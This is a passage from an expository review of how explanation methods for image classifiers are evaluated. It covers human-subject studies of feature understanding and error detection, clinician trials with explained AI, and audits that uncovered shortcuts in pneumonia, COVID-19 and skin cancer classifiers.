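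*AttributionLab* (2023) tests attribution methods in entirely synthetic settings. It compares this approach to a laboratory examination before deployment and concedes that the settings may look primitive beside real networks. As in a laboratory examination, failure counts for more than success. There is no reason to trust a method with a subtle marker if it cannot find an obvious planted one, whereas success shows only that the method can detect markers of about that size and strength in that kind of model.

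The provider of the X-ray model can make the test more relevant by planting flaws in copies of its own model. It could retrain some copies on chest films with planted tags, faint changes in contrast and scanner noise at several strengths, and leave others unaltered. People who do not know which copies are flawed would then examine the explanations. They might find strong tags in 9 out of 10 copies but faint changes in contrast in only 2 out of 10. Finding nothing in the model the provider sells would then be decent evidence that it has no strong, visible shortcut, but very weak evidence that it does not rely on faint changes in contrast.

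## Experiments with people who use the explanations

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still mean nothing to a radiologist, or it can make her more likely to accept wrong scores. Tests with planted flaws can detect these problems only if people take part. Researchers have therefore asked people to work out what a feature responds to, to predict or check a classifier's outputs, and to diagnose patients with the classifier's help.

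### Understanding a single feature

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could predict which of two photographs would strongly activate a feature map in Inception V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. For each map, participants first studied images that activate it very strongly and others that activate it very weakly. They then chose between two new photographs, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

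In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images from feature visualisation and 92% of the time with real photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had intended only as a baseline. When they were right, they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were more often very confident. A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between lay participants and people who knew about convolutional networks. Accuracy also depended on the number of examples. With a single strongly activating image, which is how publications often present a feature, participants were right 65% of the time if the image was synthetic and 73% if it was a photograph.

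In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task on a much larger scale, testing 767 units from nine models with more than 1,900 crowd workers. The models had between 6.8 and 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million images. With photographs, participants scored about 80% for every model. No later model was easier to understand than the oldest, GoogLeNet (another name for Inception V1), and the most recent designs did slightly worse.

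These scores are close to the best that people could achieve, because the new photographs came from the extremes of each unit's activations. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder by taking the strongly activating photograph from the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply with real reference images, and almost to chance with synthetic ones. People had learned what activates a unit most, but not how it responds to less extreme images. The harder task would be unfair if units responded to different things at different strengths. This is less likely because the activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peaks, but it is still possible. For the X-ray model, a radiologist might learn from nine films that a unit responds to large, bright markers and still not know how it responds to an ordinary film.

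In May 2026 Colin and colleagues reported a flaw in the task. Participants see images that activate the unit only weakly, so they can sometimes answer by elimination. If those images all show corn and so does one of the two new photographs, participants can choose the other without knowing what the unit detects. To measure the effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Without elimination, participants should then have scored 50%, the level expected from guessing. For the convolutional network ResNet-50, 62 participants scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For the vision transformer ViT-B/32, 46 participants scored 53.6% over 1,840 trials (51.3% to 55.9%).

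Raw scores are therefore not comparable between models. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues point out that the order reverses if each score is measured from the model's baseline, because ResNet-50 then gains 23 points (83 − 60.0) and ViT-B/32 gains 26.4 (80 − 53.6). But the reversal depends on the method of correction. Someone who already gets 60% by elimination can gain only 40 more points. ResNet-50's gain is 23/40 of the possible gain, or 57.5%, and ViT-B/32's is 26.4/46.4, or 56.9%, which is practically a tie. The control experiment is a good reason to distrust the original ranking, but it does not show which model should rank higher.

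### Clicks and descriptions

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between photographs with two tasks that participants cannot solve by eliminating a wrong photograph. They also tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. They used the same 559 ImageNet photographs for every model and selected the three features that contributed most to the model's prediction for each photograph.

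The click task, described in section 6, compares a participant's click on a new photograph with a RISE heat map of the feature. Let p be the share of the map's pixels whose values are no higher than the clicked pixel's, and let p_μ be the same share for the map's mean value. Then

score = 0.5 − 0.5 × (p_μ − p)/p_μ, if p < p_μ

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ), otherwise

If p = 0.9 and p_μ = 0.6, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.875. On a map with one small hot spot, most pixels lie below the mean, so p_μ might be 0.9. A click with p = 0.9 then scores only 0.5, because it landed on a pixel of average value.

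Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as the chance score, but random clicks would score lower on most maps. The average score for random clicks is 0.75 − p_μ/2, which is 0.45 for the first map and 0.30 for the second. However, a participant who understood nothing could probably beat random clicking by choosing the main object in the picture. A score well above 0.5 is therefore some evidence of understanding, but it is hard to say how much.

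In the description task, participants write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues use CLIP to compute the similarity between the description and the image regions where the feature is most active, which they call plausibility. Its chance level is 0.19, and in practice it ranges from 0.13 to 0.35. They also measure agreement, the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. CLIP is also one of the models being tested, so it might favour descriptions of its own features, but six alternative scoring models gave broadly similar results.

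After quality checks, 377 participants and about 13,400 responses remained. Two of the six models, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets so that they can be put to many uses later. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with captions. The table shows each model's median scores and participants' average confidence.

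| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click score (out of 100) | 80.3 | 86 | 71 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Similarity of descriptions to image regions | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement between descriptions | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the model of the same size trained on labelled data, on the click task and on both measures of the descriptions. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest click score and the lowest agreement. A developer who asked people only whether they understood the features would have picked one of the lowest-scoring models.

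How well a model outlined objects or grouped their parts did not predict how well people understood its features, and neither did its classification accuracy (see section 2). The best predictor was locality, meaning how concentrated a feature's heat maps are. Its correlation was 0.91 with the click score, 0.99 with the similarity measure and 0.82 with agreement. Models also scored higher if their broad similarity judgements matched people's, for example on whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, though this was clear on only one of the two datasets that Colin and colleagues used. Matching people's finer judgements, such as how alike two butterflies look, made no significant difference.

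The paper tests about 27 correlations across only six models, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. The result for locality is stronger than that, and it is unlikely to come from the scoring formula, since agreement between descriptions does not depend on heat maps. However, participants had seen heat maps as part of the explanation, and a diffuse map gives them less information, so the explanation may have been harder to understand, rather than the feature itself.

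If the result carries over to X-rays, people would easily understand a feature for a metal marker, which occupies one small area, but would struggle with a feature for a scanner's texture, which covers the whole film. The attribution methods in section 6 also worked poorly on cues spread over the image.

### Predicting what a classifier will do

People may understand many features and still be unable to predict a classifier's output. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) trained 1,150 crowd workers to make such predictions. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the classifier's outputs, and most groups also saw heat maps. They then predicted its outputs for seven new images without heat maps. The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of a group trained without heat maps, so a ratio above 1 means the maps helped.

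One of the classifiers told huskies from wolves by the background. It mislabelled half the images, so participants could not predict its answers just by recognising the animal. In the last round, participants who had trained with Grad-CAM heat maps predicted 84.1% of its answers correctly, against 62.9% for those who had trained without heat maps. A heat map that did not depend on the classifier did not help, so the benefit did not come merely from having something more to look at.

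A second classifier distinguished leaves from two plant families that people could not tell apart by shape. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly, but the gains were smaller, with overall ratios of 1.11 to 1.13. A third classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six methods helped.

The researchers attribute this to the limit described in section 2, that a heat map shows which regions of an image the classifier relies on but not which features of those regions it uses. A highlight on the snow is enough to reveal the rule for the huskies, but a highlight on the foxes' ears doesn't show whether their size, shape or colour matters. In support, they found that heat maps were less useful the more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. They tested only three classification tasks, so this pattern could have other causes,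 but it fits what the methods compute.

How well a method did in deletion tests did not predict how useful it was to people. If anything, methods that did better were slightly less useful. Faithfulness may still be important, since deletion tests are a doubtful measure of it, as section 6 explained, and a faithful map may be too complicated to read.

The husky experiment is encouraging for the X-ray model, whose marker is as visible as snow. It seems to conflict with the study by Adebayo and colleagues in section 6, where heat maps did not lead people to reject a flawed dog classifier. However, the people in that study had to decide whether to recommend a model, while those in the husky experiment only had to predict a model's answers and had practised on examples. A person could correctly predict that the model will call a husky in snow a wolf and still not realise how serious this mistake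 would be in use.

### Catching mistakes

A radiologist usually sees the model's answer and has to decide whether to accept it. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested 320 lay people on this task, using photographs labelled by ResNet-34. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence score. Some also saw a heat map, and others saw three similar training images with the same label (nearest neighbours). One type of heat map came from a program that highlights the most eye-catching object without using the classifier.

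The test images included ordinary photographs and adversarial ones, which the researchers had altered very slightly to make the classifier fail. The table gives the average share of correct decisions.

| What people saw besides the image and label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Score and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Score and Extremal Perturbation, a masking method | 73.9% | 56.7% |
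| Score and the map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Score and nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with nearest neighbours than with Grad-CAM, and their results did not differ significantly between the heat maps. On dog breeds, they did significantly worse with nearest neighbours or Extremal Perturbation than with the confidence score alone. The neighbours often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the correct one, which a lay person would take as confirmation of the model's answer.

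The results look better if one leaves out the adversarial images and weights the rest by how often each kind occurs. On ImageNet, an automatic rule that accepted the classifier's answer whenever its confidence passed the best threshold was 80.8% accurate. People with confidence scores reached 84.8%, and people with heat maps up to 88.8%. But the heat map that ignored the classifier also improved accuracy, so the maps may have helped by drawing people's attention to the object rather than by teaching them anything about the classifier. On dog breeds, people with confidence scores did worse than the automatic rule's 81.1%, with or without heat maps. People with nearest neighbours did slightly better than the rule, at 82.9%. So an explanation that helped on ordinary photographs did harm when the test included many adversarial images, on which the classifier was always wrong.

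Eleven machine learning researchers also did the ImageNet task. The six who were shown nearest neighbours were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who were shown Grad-CAM heat maps were right 68.0% of the time. These groups are too small for a firm conclusion, but there is no sign that expertise in the method made heat maps more useful.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) looked more closely at misplaced belief. It used 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each to compare four kinds of explanation: Grad-CAM, BagNet (a model that adds up evidence from small image regions), ProtoPNet and ProtoTree (which arranges prototypes in a decision tree). In one task, people saw a single prediction about a bird with its explanation and said whether they believed the prediction.

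| | Believed when correct | Believed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

With Grad-CAM, participants' belief was only about five points higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Kim and colleagues attribute such results to confirmation bias. However, the experiment had no comparison group without explanations, because participants did not see the birds' names and would have had nothing else to judge. It therefore cannot show how much of the misplaced belief the explanations caused.

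In a second task, people saw four possible answers, each with an explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM explanations of bird images, people chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4% when it was wrong. The explanations therefore helped mainly when accepting the classifier's answer would have worked just as well.

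Participants still valued the explanations. They were asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it. On average, they wanted 6.2 percentage points more accuracy for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. Judging by these answers, a hospital might accept a less accurate X-ray model in exchange for explanations that do not help its staff find errors.

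People's ratings of how similar two image fragments looked also had almost no relation to the scores of ProtoTree, a prototype model, with a correlation of 0.06. This suggests that prototype networks often match fragments for reasons nobody can see, a possibility raised in Section 2. But the design of HIVE may have put these models at a disadvantage. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that the fine-grained ratings of vague qualities that participants had to give are unreliable. It also objects that HIVE hid the activation values and grouped prototypes by class, which the models themselves don't do.

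In their 2021 paper, Colin and colleagues also objected that simplifying some explanations for participants makes comparisons unfair. ProtoTree's full tree had 511 decision nodes, but in HIVE, Kim and colleagues asked people to judge only the last two steps because pilot participants had found the full version overwhelming. If other participants would have found it overwhelming too, the full version would probably have scored no better, and a hospital should count the need for simplification against the method.

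Nguyen et al. and Kim et al. both found that how well a heat map overlaps the object in a picture is a poor predictor of how well people perform when using it. The highest correlation Nguyen et al. measured was 0.22. A vendor's claim that its heat maps locate lesions accurately is therefore not evidence that they help radiologists decide.

### Do clinicians diagnose better?

Clinicians have expertise that crowd workers usually lack, and this could matter a great deal when they use explanations. Most lay people cannot say which features separate two dog breeds, but a radiologist who sees a highlighted shadow can judge whether it is a lesion or a rib.

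*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* provides some support for this. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, some with a black-box AI and others with an AI that explained its output. Mean balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the black box and 83.8% with explanations, a difference of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the diseased films and the healthy films that a reader gets right. Both groups had the same disease detection rate, 90.4%. If that is the share of diseased films they recognised, the whole improvement came from healthy films:

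black box: 2 × 79.1 − 90.4 = 67.8% of healthy films correct

explained: 2 × 83.8 − 90.4 = 77.2% of healthy films correct

The explanations would then have prevented about nine false alarms per 100 healthy films without helping to find any more disease. This is a benefit, since false alarms lead to unnecessary scans and worry, but people usually expect an AI that "improves diagnosis" to find more disease.

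*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a smaller effect in a study of 35 neurosurgeons. Each read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with SmoothGrad heat maps as well. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the heat maps. The second increase was not statistically significant, and because the heat maps always came last, practice might account for some of it.

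In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested a system that gives explanations in terms that dermatologists use. The explanations increased clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. The study had 116 participating clinicians, according to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*. In a later dermatology study, explanations raised accuracy.

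The follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. Balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with an AI that explained its diagnoses than with a standard one. If both kinds of image were equally common, that is roughly one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. The result was statistically significant, but with so few images it could depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose. The dermatologists also fixed their gaze more often when they disagreed with the system. The researchers interpret this as greater mental effort, and a busy clinic may not leave time for it.

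These averages combine cases in which the AI is right with cases in which it is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues separated the two in a vignette trial, published in *JAMA* in 2023, in which clinicians judged written cases instead of treating patients. Some of the AI advice came from deliberately biased models, for example ones biased against older or obese patients. *An Exploratory Study*, a later test of language models on urological images, cites the trial as finding that the biased advice significantly lowered clinicians' accuracy.

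Some experiments cannot detect this danger. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a test, even a persuasive but empty explanation would improve people's accuracy if it made them follow the advice more often. The researchers acknowledge the limitation and recommend testing how people respond to different kinds of AI error.

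### Accuracy and confidence

An explanation can improve accuracy in a trial without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a radiologist working alone is right on 80% of films. With the X-ray model, she follows its answer 70% of the time and otherwise relies on her own judgement. If the model is right on 90% of films, her accuracy is

0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8) + 0.1 × (0.3 × 0.8) = 87%

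Now the developer adds a heat map so convincing that she follows the model 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong:

0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) + 0.1 × (0.1 × 0.8) = 89%

A trial would record an improvement of two points. At hospital C, where the model is right on about 10% of films, the same heat map would lower her accuracy from 31% to 17%. Experimenters should therefore report how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice. The heat map raises both rates in this example, but a helpful explanation would raise only the rate of accepting correct advice.

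Many studies measure trust instead, which does not distinguish between these possibilities either. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* reviews seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with higher trust, one was unclear, and two found little or no effect. In one of the seven, about 70% of the pathologists who answered said that explanations had increased their trust. This helps predict whether they will adopt a product, but greater trust would be good for patients only if the product were reliable enough to justify it.

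*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* uses interviews with radiologists to compare three forms of explanation for an AI that determines how far a cancer has spread. The radiologists most trusted the form that resembled clinical reasoning, although it took more effort to read. A simpler form let them check individual lesions and notice local errors, and their confidence fell when they found any. An abstract diagram often undermined trust, and it also reduced confidence when it revealed errors in the overall decision. A company that chose its explanations by trust ratings would therefore probably drop the ones that expose its system's errors.

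Crowd workers felt most confident about the features of DINOv2 but understood them poorly, and crowd workers in HIVE would have given up accuracy for explanations that hardly helped them. In both cases, people's feelings about an explanation were a poor guide to what it helped them do, and the interviews suggest that the same may be true of clinicians.

Together, the experiments also provide weaker evidence that real examples are often easier to use than more technical explanations. Photographs worked better than synthetic images for understanding a unit, and nearest neighbours worked better than heat maps on ImageNet. The dog breed results show, however, that examples help only people who can see the relevant difference between them.

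The results conflict most for heat maps and similar explanations of single outputs. These explanations helped a lot with huskies, didn't help with foxes and sometimes did harm with dog breeds. The radiologists gained nearly five points from explanations, while the neurosurgeons gained almost nothing. Expertise may explain part of the difference, since a heat map shows which area of an image affected the output but not what in that area mattered, and a specialist can fill that in. The kind of error matters too, because a heat map reveals a model's reliance on the wrong area more easily than its misreading of the right one. None of these experiments varied both factors, so this account is still a guess. If it is correct, a heat map should help a radiologist notice the marker but not a faint scanner texture over the lungs.

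Few of the clinical studies are strong enough to resolve the disagreement. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight of the studies it reviewed, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. One of those eight randomly assigned 118 people, none of them clinicians, to three kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals, which show how an image would have to change to get a different answer, gave better understanding and more trust than two attribution methods.

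### From test cases to routine use

The experiments with crowd workers were short. In HIVE, people spent about seven minutes with Grad-CAM and fourteen with ProtoPNet. They had no patient to worry about, no colleague to ask and little reason to doubt an explanation. A single session also cannot show how people respond to explanations over time. A radiologist who uses the same product for a year may learn that its heat maps always highlight one corner and report the problem, or she may stop looking at them after the first week.

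Vignette studies involve the right professionals but leave out much of clinical practice. Clinicians cannot call the patient back or order another film, and they know that researchers are watching, which may make them more careful than they would be at the end of a night shift. The simulated-use study in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* is an attempt to get closer to practice by having radiologists assess lung nodules as they would at work. One of its hypotheses is that explanations will lead radiologists to use the AI's recommendations more often. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how often the recommendations are right.

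Test sets also tend to contain more disease and more AI errors than ordinary work. This is sensible, because each participant would otherwise see too few of either, but it changes what participants expect. If half the films in a trial show pneumonia, a radiologist will look for it more actively than at hospital C, where 10% of patients have it. Explanations prevented nine false alarms per 100 healthy films, but they might prevent fewer in a clinic where radiologists raise fewer to begin with.

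Rare errors are the hardest to study and matter most for the duty of human oversight described in section 3. If an X-ray model is wrong on 5% of films, a radiologist who reads 50 will see two or three errors. Estimating how often radiologists catch such errors, to within about ten percentage points, takes roughly 100 wrong outputs. That means about 2,000 film readings in each group, or more if some readers are much better than others. A hospital could collect that many in routine use if it recorded the model's output, the radiologist's decision and the patient's eventual diagnosis.

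## Audits of classifiers built for real use

An audit examines a classifier built for a real task, and the auditors usually do not know in advance which shortcuts it has learned. Their results are harder to verify than those of tests with planted flaws, but the flaws they find could affect patients. Auditors can test the classifier on data from elsewhere or examine it with interpretation methods, and sometimes only one of these approaches reveals the problem.

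Most of the medical audits measure performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The hypothetical X-ray model in section 1 closely resembles a real case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on chest films from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai. They tested the networks on new films from both systems and on films from a third, in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films, but only 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's.

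A network trained on films from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from the two combined and 0.815 on films from Indiana. But its AUC was only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's films alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. Most patients with pneumonia were at Mount Sinai and most without it were at NIH, so a network could rank the combined films well just by recognising the hospital. Ranking them by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

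Zech and colleagues tested whether networks exploit such differences by training them on groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the two systems. When the rates were equal, the AUC was 0.739 on new films from those systems and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on films from the two systems but was only 0.641 on films from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 films there showed pneumonia, but one would expect this pattern if the network was using the hospital as a shortcut.

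None of this required an interpretation method. The researchers used one on a separate network, which they had trained to identify the hospital system and which was right on more than 99.9% of films from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its heat maps highlighted the metal marker in the corner. However, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH film were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, so covering the marker would not have hidden the hospital. Because the maps describe the hospital network, they show that the marker was available as a shortcut but not that the pneumonia network used it.

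A classifier built for a single hospital can have the same problem. Another network separated Mount Sinai's portable films of inpatients from those of emergency patients without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers had to look through the images to learn how it did this. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency films with inverted colours.

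### COVID-19 and its many shortcuts

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported that networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these groups had taken all their positive X-rays from one set of sources and all their negative ones from another. In such a dataset, any consistent difference between the sources predicts the disease perfectly.

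They trained networks in the same way, using positive films mostly from figures in scientific papers and negative films from NIH. A later version of the study, in DeGrave's doctoral thesis *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), gives an AUC of 0.992 on new films from the same sources and 0.76 on films from the Valencia region of Spain. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the networks lost about half of their advantage over chance. All ten network designs performed worse on the outside films, including three that other groups had designed or adapted for COVID-19.

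The outside test revealed a problem but not its cause. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows from journal figures, and the edges of the image. The researchers then trained generative networks to make negative films look positive and vice versa. The generated films differed from the originals in the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of disease, but also in the markers and the brightness of the borders.

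The researchers confirmed that the classifier used the markers by editing the films. When they replaced the marker on one negative film with the marker from a positive film, the classifier's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the estimate significantly less, and the researchers found the same effect when they repeated the experiment on a random sample of films.

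Other teams had used saliency maps on similar models and missed the problem. According to DeGrave, they typically reported maps for one to three X-rays and noted no shortcuts. Even reassuring maps can be misleading. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux report heat maps that highlighted lung areas radiologists also consider important, yet their experiments revealed bias from the dataset.

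Testing on outside data can also fail to reveal shortcuts. In both of DeGrave's datasets, a higher proportion of men than women had COVID-19, and networks could recognise a patient's sex almost perfectly on films from new hospitals. A classifier that used sex as a cue would therefore still benefit from it in an outside test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. That estimate is partly a judgement, because they showed that a network could learn to recognise sex but did not show how much the COVID-19 classifier relied on it.

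Chest drains are the clearest example of a shortcut that a test at another hospital could miss. The thesis cites studies in which classifiers for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, relied on the drains, which doctors insert after diagnosis. Hospitals everywhere use these drains, so a classifier might do well at a new hospital and still fail on the untreated patients, who are the only ones who need a diagnosis.

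### Repairs and re-tests

DeGrave reports that the team cropped the COVID-19 films to the central 75% to remove the text markers that served as a cue, then retrained the networks. Performance on outside data did not improve. The researchers suspect that the films contained many redundant shortcuts, so a network that lost one could use another. Randomly flipping and rotating the training images did not help significantly either.

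The team retrained the network on better data, films of patients with and without COVID-19 from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period. The AUC on outside data rose from 0.70 to 0.80, although this collection was about a twentieth the size of the earlier Spanish one. The saliency maps shifted towards the lungs but still highlighted some of the old shortcuts. The outside data for this re-test, the collection of journal figures and NIH films, has severe shortcuts of its own, so the network may not have reached 0.80 from signs of disease alone.

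Interpretation methods mattered less to this repair than it may seem. They identified the marker, but removing it did not help. The remedy that worked addressed how the data had been collected, which anyone could have criticised after reading where the films came from. The maps and edited films were still useful as evidence that the danger was real.

Developers can also look for shortcuts before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test for one cue, such as image sharpness or contrast. If a network can separate a collection's positive films from its negative ones better than chance, a diagnostic model could use that cue as a shortcut. COVIDx, an early public collection from computer scientists, failed the tests for both sharpness and contrast. Three collections that medical professionals had curated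 passed, but they could still contain shortcuts that the networks didn't test for.

### Ink on the skin and a tag on a photograph

Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it, so ink can become a sign of melanoma in training images. Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested for this in a skin cancer classifier with CE approval, which allows a product to be sold in the EU. According to DeGrave, they compared the classifier's outputs before and after applying ink to patients' skin. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* reports that the ink led the classifier to rate several harmless moles as more dangerous, which significantly reduced its specificity, the share of harmless moles it classified correctly. Cropping out the ink solved the problem for those pictures but did not change the classifier.

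The mole is the same in the pictures with and without ink, so a difference in the classifier's output can be attributed to the ink. A drop in performance at another clinic is harder to explain, because the patients and cameras also differ. However, comparing paired pictures works only for a cue that the investigator already suspects.

Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) used heat maps to show that a classifier for everyday photographs recognised horses partly by a source tag in the corner of many horse pictures. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The standard test images came from the same collection and included the same tag, so accuracy on them did not reveal the problem.

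### Skin cancer classifiers and counterfactual images

Heat maps are less suited to pictures of skin, where relevant properties such as colour and texture often overlap or extend over the whole image. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore used counterfactuals, which are images altered to change the classifier's output. The journal version of this audit is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

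One audit tested five classifiers on distinguishing melanomas from harmless lookalikes. It used both ordinary clinical photographs and dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin.

| Classifier | Origin | One notable finding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a famous academic model, trained on the original data | Pinker images looked more benign to it |
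| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic model; a later version has CE approval | On dermoscopic images, a type it was not trained on, it did not treat darker moles as more suspicious |
| Scanoma | Smartphone app | Pinker images looked more malignant to it, and visible skin grooves looked more benign |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Smartphone app | It used irregular pigment networks, as dermatologists do |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller, retrained version of a competition winner | Darker background skin counted towards melanoma more often than in the other models |

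For each classifier f, the researchers trained a generator G that takes a picture x and a target level c from 0 to 9. The training rewarded the generator for meeting three conditions:

1. A second network cannot tell the generated picture from a real one.
2. f(G(x, c)) ≈ c/10 + 0.05, so that c = 9, for example, asks for a malignancy score of about 0.95.
3. G(G(x, c′), c) ≈ x, where c is the level of the original picture. Altering the picture and then asking for the original score should restore the original, which encourages the generator to keep the same mole and change as little as possible.

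DeGrave and colleagues modified an existing method so that the first condition would not mislead auditors. In the original method, the second network compared generated pictures with real ones that the classifier had scored at the target level. If high-scoring pictures often included a ruler, the generator would learn to add rulers even if the classifier ignored them, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that rulers affected the score. The modified method compares generated pictures with all real pictures, so training no longer rewards the generator for adding rulers.

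The auditors generated a pair of counterfactuals from each original picture, one meant to be classified as benign and the other as malignant. They compared the two counterfactuals with each other, not with the original, so any distortion that the generator adds to every picture should appear in both and cancel out. They discarded pairs that did not fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold or that had visible defects. They kept 92 clinical photographs and 100 dermoscopic images for which all five classifiers had usable pairs, for a total of 960 pairs.

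Two dermatologists then examined the pairs independently and in random order, without knowing which classifier was involved or which picture it had classified as malignant. They said which picture looked more like melanoma and listed the differences they could see. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, and the researchers grouped these descriptions into a list of attributes. For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists chose from this list and could still add free text. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so 960 pairs would take each dermatologist about 24 hours. Training each of the ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and image type, took between a week and a month on one graphics processor.

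Darker pigment in the mole was the most frequent difference for every classifier. All of them treated it as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do, except ModelDerm on dermoscopic images. Several also used the number of colours in the mole. The classifiers also relied on the surrounding skin, often in contradictory ways. Brown spots nearby raised the predicted likelihood of melanoma in some classifiers and lowered it in others. Hair usually counted as a sign of a harmless mole in dermoscopic images, but sometimes as a sign of melanoma in clinical photographs.

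Darker background skin consistently raised the malignancy score, most often in SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on images of light skin. The generated images cannot show whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone itself or to lighting and camera settings. DeGrave and colleagues consider both possibilities worrying, because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately, so a classifier sensitive to lighting could also disadvantage patients with dark skin.

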